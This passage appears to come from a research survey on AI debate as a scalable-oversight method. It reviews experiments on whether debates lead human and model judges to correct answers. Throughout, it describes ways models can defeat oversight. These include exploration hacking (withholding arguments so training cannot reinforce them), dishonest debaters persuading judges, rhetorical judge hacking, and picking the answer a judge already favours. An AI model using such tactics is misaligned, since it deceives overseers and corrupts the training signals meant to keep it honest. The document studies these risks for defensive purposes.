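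The argument depends on four claims: training brings the debaters close to the best possible strategies, a model using those strategies gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases, that share stays small while the company uses the model, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. If 1% of answers are wrong, for example, the company has to be sure that errors at that rate cannot cause severe harm.

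Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. Training might fail to find the best strategies because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The researchers do not know how to rule this out reliably, but one idea is to train Bob further while keeping Alice unchanged. If her reward did not fall much, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. They strongly expect a reliable guarantee to need new methods that examine the model's internals, so debate may also come to depend on the kind of access that probes use.

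The claim that the best strategies are mostly honest requires a protocol in which obfuscated arguments lose. For this, Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time. The corrected proof and Li and colleagues' protocol have since strengthened this part of the case, but only for stable arguments. On questions without stable arguments, the protocol would give no answer. This is safe, but it makes the protocol much less useful if such questions are common.

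The human judgements at the end of the debates must also be reliable enough to reward correct answers. The theoretical protocols take those judgements as the standard of truth, so they offer no protection if people consistently misjudge the final sub-claim.

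## Do debates lead judges to the right answer?

Only experiments can show how often real judges are right after a debate. Most experiments have used people or existing models as debaters, without training them to win.

### Debates about an unread story

Several early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, supported by up to three short quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could always look at the story, and depending on the condition, they also saw the quotations, or both the quotations and the arguments. They did best when they saw the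 quotations without the arguments. The arguments gave no clear benefit, and a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted them.

One possible reason is that the writers had not replied to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They paid writers to rebut the existing arguments, and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with only the story and the quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that is not statistically significant. Arguments still made no significant difference when the researchers changed the incentives so that unsure judges would do better to abstain.

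These judges could read parts of the story themselves, but judges in a study by Michael and colleagues could not, so they had to rely on the debaters, most of whom belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good). The researchers estimate that flawed questions limited possible accuracy to about 92.5%.

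The judges' mistakes help explain the difference between debate and consultancy. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could supply it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. More skilled debaters should make this mistake less often when arguing honestly, but they may also find better lies when arguing dishonestly.

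Judges in consultancies would on average have scored better by reporting 50% immediately than by listening to the consultant. Reporting 50% immediately scores −1 under Michael and colleagues' rule, while the average score in consultancies was −1.24. The average in debates was −0.89.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations, and it lied unconvincingly. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% where it argued for the right one. The following year, Khan and colleagues did find a benefit from debate between language models, again with a text that the judge could not read.

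### Finding evidence or exposing falsehoods

Under information asymmetry, where the debaters can see a text that the judge cannot, it is hard to tell why a judge improves. An opponent may expose a false claim, or the two debaters may just find the relevant passages. In the insurance policy example, the owner decided the dispute by reading the last sentence of section 19, and a search tool that returned this sentence would have helped just as much. Parrish and colleagues' first experiment points to the second explanation, since quotations improved accuracy but arguments did not. Elasky and colleagues likewise note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence.

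Retrieval does not explain everything, though. Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted more of the story per round than their debaters did (402 characters against 362), yet the consultants' judges did worse. Who chooses the quotations seems to matter. An opponent has a reason to show the judge the passage that a dishonest speaker would leave out. A claim also becomes more believable if the opponent cannot answer it, even without a quotation.

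Kenton and colleagues tested this more directly in 2024, using nine sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Three sets came with an article that was hidden from the judge, and the other six had no hidden information. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. On the questions with a hidden article, all but the weakest judge did better after a debate than with no help. But every judge, including the weakest, did best when it could read the article.

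When nothing was hidden from the judge, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate after a debate than when it answered alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Debate made Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, although Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and had little to learn from them. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers tune models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. If so, some training as a judge might help.

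The difference matters because scalable oversight has to work when the supervisor has all the material but cannot assess it. The owner of the login page can open every code file. A debate that only pointed to the relevant lines would be useful, but the owner would also need an explanation of what is wrong with them.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate beat consultancy on every task, even where it did no better than letting the judge answer alone. They call consultancy a weak baseline because their consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues had designed consultancy this way to represent a worst case of training from human feedback, in which reviewers cannot tell true answers from false ones.

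A simple remedy is to give the judge two consultants, one for each answer, who do not reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares this setup with debate, using debaters the researchers trained.

| Questions | One consultant | Two consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

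On easy questions, almost all of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant comes from hearing both sides. On hard questions, a little more than half of the advantage does, so having the two sides answer each other adds at most a modest benefit.

Another remedy is to let the consultant argue for the answer it thinks is right, which is called open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues' consultant chose the right answer on 88% of the questions about hidden articles, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right just as often. Their judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. When one debater chose an answer and another argued against it, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall, judges were less accurate than in open consultancy on the hidden articles, and the strongest judge was about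 as accurate on the other tasks.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which method would make a good training reward. If a model is usually right, a judge who trusts it blindly will be accurate, but the model would earn just as much by lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose to measure the incentive itself. They have a model argue for the true answer and record the probability p_true that the judge then gives to that answer. They also have it argue for the false answer and record the probability p_false that the judge gives to the false one. The agent score difference is

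log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Suppose a judge believes a truthful consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms, so honesty is rewarded slightly more than lying. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, however accurate the judge may look. When two copies of a model debate by writing at the same time, both probabilities come from the same exchange and add up to 1. A judge who gives the true answer 0.8 must give the false one 0.2, so the difference is about 1.39.

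Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a calculator that only some of the debaters could use. Debate gave the strongest incentive to be honest. Consultancy gave a weaker incentive than rewarding the model for agreeing with a judge who had heard no arguments. The trial was small, and the researchers produced the lies by telling models to defend the wrong answer. If models lie as clumsily on request as GPT-4 did for Michael and colleagues, the measure will make a method look safer than it is. The judge can also believe particular lies even when the average result is good, and a model could learn to tell those lies during training, as with the lie detectors in SOLiD.

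### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already had opinions about the topic, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o argued about claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Judges gave an answer, questioned the debaters or the consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

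| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven percentage points. Mainstream judges were 15 points less accurate after consultancy than after debate, and about half of that gap arose because the consultant misled them. For sceptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

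Judges could partly tell whether a consultant was right. When the consultant contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge switched about 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. In debates, where each side had an opponent, mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% in consultancy.

This is better evidence than the story experiments provide that debate can help people assess claims they care about. However, GPT-4o could cite reference sources, so retrieval may again explain part of the gain. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges. On the COVID-19 claims, model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for model judges without such a persona.

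### The 2026 experiment with 507 people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no source text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. On supersonic aircraft, for instance, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

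Each of the 507 people took part in only one session and chose a statement before and after it. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This let them measure how often a debate corrected a mistaken judge and how often it misled a correct one. The p-values in the table include a correction for the number of tests.

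| What the participants did | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The main result is the 16-point rise in the first row, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The rise looks large partly because this group started below 50%. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. If that was the group's size, a standard 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%,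 so this result alone does not establish that judges did better than guessing.

The other rows strengthen the case somewhat. Accuracy was between 54% and 63% in all four groups that read a debate, compared with 48.8% after consultancy. It is unlikely that all four groups would exceed 50% by chance. The evidence suggests that debate helped these judges a little, though they were still wrong about two times in five.

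Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit appears to carry over to related questions. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The p-value of 1.0 comes from comparing the 58.4% accuracy on related questions with guessing, and it neither supports a benefit nor rules one out. The researchers rely instead on how close the 58.4% is to the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had read about. With groups this small, the true accuracy on related questions could be 13 points lower than on the original ones, or 15 points higher.

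Judges who were more confident were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who read a debate alone with those who read one before a discussion among people, and found that 61.3% were correct. Among the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were correct. A developer could therefore get more reliable verdicts by discarding those given with less confidence, but would then have no verdict on most questions. No subject experts had checked the statements, so a few of the answers marked wrong may have been defensible.

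### Votes and discussions among judges

A majority vote among judges can be more accurate than a single judge if their mistakes are independent. If each of three judges is right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. With seven judges, the probability is about 71%. This calculation doesn't apply when the judges share a misconception, because they then tend to be wrong together.

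Carro and colleagues got their best results with human judges by combining the judges' answers into votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards (p = .028 in both cases). They calculated the votes from individual answers they had already collected, so the results are not independent of the figures in the table.

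Talking about the debate did not help. People who discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes went from 63.0% correct to 62.2%. People who discussed it with two language models, each arguing for one of the statements, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change.

The researchers could control the make-up of groups more closely when the judges were models. They told some judges to start with a true general belief and others with a false one, and set up groups in which either view had a majority of one. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion mostly led them to conform. In groups of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Requiring groups of three to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

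Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006) in groups of seven judges drawn from different models, while accuracy in groups of seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed groups also had varied personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve results, as one would expect if extra judges repeat the same mistakes.

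### When a critic helps a model judge

Single model judges gained less from debates than people did. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance (p = .068). It fell by a similar amount after consultancy. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. Carro and colleagues note that the larger models probably knew most of the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate, and a persuasive case for the false statement could still mislead them.

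Elasky and colleagues explain more precisely when a model judge benefits from debate. In their experiments, a stronger model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer, with a debate in which a critic as strong as the proposer also said whether it agreed with the answer and why.

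They measured success by macro-F1, because a judge who accepts every answer can still have high accuracy. If 70% of the answers are correct, such a judge is right 70% of the time but never identifies a wrong answer. The F1 for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with the share of answers deserving it that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". The judge who accepts everything scores about 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so their macro-F1 is about 0.41.

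| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
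| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was alone. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic could add little. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that alone wasn't enough for a pair to benefit.

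The judge also had to check what the critic said. The last column, based on a review of transcripts, gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself. In the two pairs without a benefit, the judge checked much less for itself once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a program that had to build a tree, a branching structure of n points, whose branch sizes add up to a given total s. The program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic then pointed to the case n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. The judge worked through the case and rejected the program.

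In the other example, a program gave the wrong result when n was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks claiming that the program handled this case separately. The program contained no such code, and the judge confidently dismissed a correct objection. The owner of the login page could make the same mistake by assuming that someone has already dealt with the problem the critic describes.

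In the pairs that benefited, the critic led the judge to accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, while the share of correct answers the judge rejected stayed about the same. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts.

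The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. When Elasky and colleagues used a simpler judge instruction with the larger Qwen pair, consultancy improved and debate's lead on the code problems shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so with only five pairs it is hard to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general ability. The two conditions would fit Kenton and colleagues' results, in which debate failed to help either a very weak judge or one as strong as the debaters. But Elasky and colleagues do not claim to explain those results, because their diagnosis doesn't apply directly to debates in which each side must defend an assigned answer.

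They recommend testing both conditions before using debate on a new kind of task. A developer can take a small set of answers known to be right or wrong, compare the critic's verdicts with those of the judge alone, and then read some debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If either test fails, they do not expect more rounds of argument to help.

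## Can a persuasive model win a debate for a false answer?

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a critic helped only the judges who checked its claims. A judge who can't or doesn't check them depends on how well each side argues. If one model describes the flaw in the login page clumsily and another dismisses it skilfully, the owner may keep the unsafe code.

If only the debater arguing for the false answer becomes more persuasive, the honest debater may be unable to keep up. The risk is smaller when both improve, because the honest debater also gets better at defending the truth. But the dishonest debater may not need more skill than its opponent if it uses tactics that sway the judge regardless of the evidence, such as long answers or technical language. Winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors is called judge hacking.

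### When both debaters become more persuasive

Much of the optimism about persuasive debaters comes from Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiments. Judges chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one on the harder questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, but could not read the story themselves. Two copies of a model debated for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. In the comparison condition, a single consultant could write up to 300 words per argument, so that judges read about the same amount in both conditions.

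The researchers wanted a measure of persuasiveness that did not require knowing the right answers, so they counted how often the judge chose a debater's answer. Because some answers are easier to defend, each pair of debaters also swapped sides. The researchers then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which

P(debater 1 beats debater 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

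E₁ and E₂ are the debaters' ratings. Equal ratings give each debater a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points gives the stronger one a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91%.

To make a debater more persuasive without retraining it, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 32 versions of each argument. A second model, which like the judge had not read the story, picked the version it rated most likely to convince the judge. In some cases, another model also criticised a draft and the debater revised it. Combining these methods with four language models produced 20 debaters of varying skill, which competed in a tournament.

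Debaters earned higher ratings when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When two copies of the same debater argued about new questions, the judge was right more often if that debater was more persuasive. This was true even when the judge was a different model from the one that had picked the arguments.

In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, and the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so selecting among many arguments mostly helped them find better ways to mislead.

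With the most persuasive debater, GPT-4 Turbo choosing from 16 versions of each argument, judges reached the following accuracy:

| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the difference was statistically significant both when they only read the transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could also ask questions (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make them more accurate in debates. In an earlier study, people who could read the whole story answered 89% of the harder questions correctly. They would probably have done better on the questions in this experiment, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

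### Why the truth had an advantage

One reason is that being persuasive in this experiment partly meant being good at finding evidence, since debaters could use verified quotations to prove what the story said. The more persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while the weaker ones more often made quotations up. A debater that gets better at searching the story can find the decisive passage for the right answer, but there may be no such passage for the wrong one.

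Khan and colleagues tested this by removing either the quotations or the arguments. Judges did worst with arguments alone, because the debater defending the wrong answer could more easily invent a story. They did best with quotations alone, which suggests that the arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with human writers and judges. Greater skill might not have favoured the truth if the debaters had argued about something they could not quote.

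When Khan and colleagues assigned models the wrong answer, the models often conceded the debate. The researchers reduced this problem by changing the instructions and choosing plausible wrong answers, but some of the truth's advantage may still have come from the models' tendency to avoid lying rather than from the difficulty of lying well. Khan and colleagues note that debate may work less well with deceptive models.

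The human trials used only the strongest debater, so the evidence that accuracy rises with persuasiveness comes from model judges. Choosing among a few dozen arguments optimises a debater only mildly, and the gains levelled off beyond 16 arguments. Training can change a debater much more, and may teach it tricks that this kind of selection would not find.

When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Better debaters might fix this. Judge accuracy did not rise when debates ran for up to six rounds, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, became less accurate after the second round.

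### Do models argue better for what they believe?

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could read the story, so they usually believed the right answer. Debate rests on the hope that lying is hard, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of belief by using questions without an agreed answer. One was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

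Four models answered 300 questions five times each, and then answered reworded versions. The experiment used only the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and those answers were treated as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared single arguments outside the debates, it preferred arguments against the writer's belief. It rated these clearer and more relevant, and they also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues note that people find lying demanding and tend to tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, but doubt that this explanation necessarily applies to language models.

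The judge's own opinions may explain the result better. On average, about 85% of its verdicts on a given question went to the same answer, regardless of which models were debating and which side each was on. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a great deal. Models with similar training may hold similar views, so a debater arguing for its own belief may also be arguing for the judge's, and could win with the weaker argument. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that sincerity itself makes a model more persuasive, and it can't show whether debate leads to the truth, because the questions have no correct answers.

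Carro and colleagues also let the models choose which side to defend. The models rarely abandoned their earlier answers when they had no information about the judge, but they switched sides much more often when the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree. This is a problem for versions of debate in which models choose their own answers, such as the 2018 proposal, because a model that mainly tries to win may choose the answer the judge already favors.

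### When one debater is stronger than the other

Most debate experiments use two copies of the same model, but in practice someone might ask a cheap model to check an expensive model's work. Even when the debaters are copies, one might deliberately withhold a good argument. Buhl and colleagues worry about this behavior, which is known as exploration hacking.

Khan and colleagues' rating formula gives a rough estimate of how much a skill gap between debaters could matter. If the judge picks the right answer 76% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, defending the truth is worth about 200 rating points. At 88%, it is worth about 346. If the liar is more skilled than its opponent, its lead reduces this advantage.

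| Liar's lead in skill | Liar's chance when neither answer is easier to defend | Judge is right if equal debaters give 76% | Judge is right if equal debaters give 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| 100 points | 64% | 64% | 80% |
| 200 points | 76% | 50% | 70% |
| 400 points | 91% | 24% | 42% |

These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment, and they assume that the effects of skill and truth add together. An honest debater could hold out against a much stronger liar by pointing to a fact that is easy to check, but could lose to an equally skilled liar who uses an obfuscated argument.

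Models' ratings can differ by more than 100 points. In Carro and colleagues' debates where the two sides took turns, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 108 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had −54, a gap of about 160 points. With each model arguing both sides, o3 won 76% of their debates. The questions had no right answer, so the result shows that one model can be much more persuasive than another, but not how often it could win when arguing for a false answer.

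Two debaters may also be equally capable but both far more capable than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) matched many judges with many debaters and rated each model separately for judging and debating. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at misleading a judge when they debated. Engels and colleagues had expected the second result, since each debater's improvement offsets the other's.

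Engels and colleagues saw a similar pattern on QuALITY and on a set of logic problems, though on a fourth set of questions neither judges nor debaters improved much. These results favor debate as long as the judge is capable enough. From the fitted trends, they project that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the debaters' general rating were 400 points above the judge's. Their projections for three other oversight tasks, such as finding a hidden flaw in code, are between 9.4% and 13.5%. This comparison makes debate look much better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while guessing almost never succeeds in the other tasks.

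The projection assumes that the trends stay linear. It also allows for a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger model. The deceptive models were all instructed to deceive, and models that had learned to deceive judges might behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests that a judge far behind two equally matched debaters would gain little from hearing them.

### Persuasion without an opponent

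There is now strong evidence that a model can be more persuasive than skilled people when nobody argues against it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a model or a person trying to persuade them. A control group chatted about a neutral topic instead.

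The models raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with a model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

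The models seem to have won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

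Across the experimental groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that a speaker had lied or made things up also barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate. A model that argues alone may therefore lose little persuasiveness by including false claims.

This finding doesn't show how often a liar would win a debate, because no opponent answered the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left listeners less chance to think of objections. In a debate, an opponent would raise those objections. The experiments on attitudes also measured whether people agreed with policy proposals, not whether they moved towards a correct answer. They compared models with people, while a debate usually has the same model on both sides, so both sides could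 make 37 claims.

A debater defending a false answer could still gain an advantage by making many claims, if refuting a claim takes longer than making one. In Kovařík and Carey's model of short debates, such a debater can win by raising more distractions than its opponent has time to answer. A strict word limit would force both sides to choose their best points. Khan and colleagues used one partly because AI judges preferred longer arguments, even poor ones.

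### Rhetoric that exploits the judge

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater could sway human judges by changing how it argued. They created debates about four detective stories. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. A colonel has large coat pockets that could hide it, but the thief is Fiona Duncan. The clue is the marks her pointed heels left in the carpet. One debater accuses Duncan and the other accuses the colonel.

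Each participant read one six-turn debate, but not the story, and chose the suspect they thought was guilty. A correct choice earned them an extra 50 cents. After exclusions, 369 participants remained.

For each story, the researchers wrote one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical technique. The techniques included repeatedly returning to facts from the opening so that they framed the whole case (anchoring), using many more words and an additional reason, adopting technical language, and relying on a logical fallacy. The researchers applied each technique both to the side accusing the culprit and to the side accusing an innocent person. This made 68 debates, 64 of them with a technique.

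On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The figure is half the difference between the last two rows of the table.

| Who used a technique | Participants | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The shift appears only when the second speaker used a technique, since the first speaker did no better with one than without one. However, only 72 people read ordinary debates, so the true figure for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 81%. The results therefore do not show that the techniques work only for second speakers.

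None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra words, with only 72 to 76 people per technique. The data can't show whether one technique works better than another.

The participants were poor judges even without manipulation. In the ordinary debates, 75% of the 32 people who heard the true accusation first identified the culprit, compared with 32% of the 40 who heard it second. Overall, about 37 of the 72 verdicts (51%) were correct. Accuracy was about the same in the manipulated debates, as expected when truthful and untruthful debaters use the techniques equally often. The experiment therefore shows that rhetoric can sway people who are close to guessing. People who could settle the dispute by checking a quotation might be harder to sway.

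Even so, verdicts like these would make a bad training reward, because a debater would gain almost nothing by arguing for the true answer but could win more often by using the right technique.

It is hard to say how large the effect would be in a real debate, partly because of how Liu and colleagues selected the manipulated debates. They tested each one on six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the technique and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point shift is therefore not an estimate of the effect of ordinary jargon or wordiness. But a developer who trains debaters to win also selects for arguments that work on a judge, so the selected debates may be realistic in that respect.

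The other feature makes the test easier for the manipulator. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the new version. In a real debate, the opponent could point out a fallacy, translate the jargon or object that the extra detail proves nothing. The experiment did not test whether such replies would help.

Few participants recognised the manipulation. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% correctly identified the side using the technique. They had chosen that side less often than the others (48% against 63%), perhaps because noticing the technique protected them, or perhaps because people were more willing to call a side biased after deciding against it. Being familiar with a technique made no difference.

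Liu and colleagues also report that people were more accurate when the true accusation came first (63%) than when it came second (41%). But the order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories differed greatly in difficulty. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. People may have been more accurate when the truth came first simply because those stories were easier.

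### Judges who favour an answer from the start

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and accept evidence that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues (2026) identify it as a problem for scalable oversight. Liu and colleagues left it out of their experiment because a debater cannot easily create it through text alone. But a debater can exploit it by choosing the answer or framing the judge already prefers, as the models in Carro and colleagues' experiment did when they switched sides.

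The owner of the login page, for instance, may hope the code is safe because fixing it would cost money. A model that detects this hope can open by saying the code is safe, and its critic then has to overcome the owner's hope as well as the model's arguments. If developers rewarded models for winning such debates, the models could learn to open with the answer each judge wants.

People can be persuaded to change their prior beliefs. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% of those who had talked to a person, depending on the kind of persuader. This ability could help a dishonest debater as well as an honest one trying to correct a mistaken judge. Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19 are more encouraging, because they made both mainstream and sceptical judges more accurate.

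### Why a small flaw in the judge can matter a great deal

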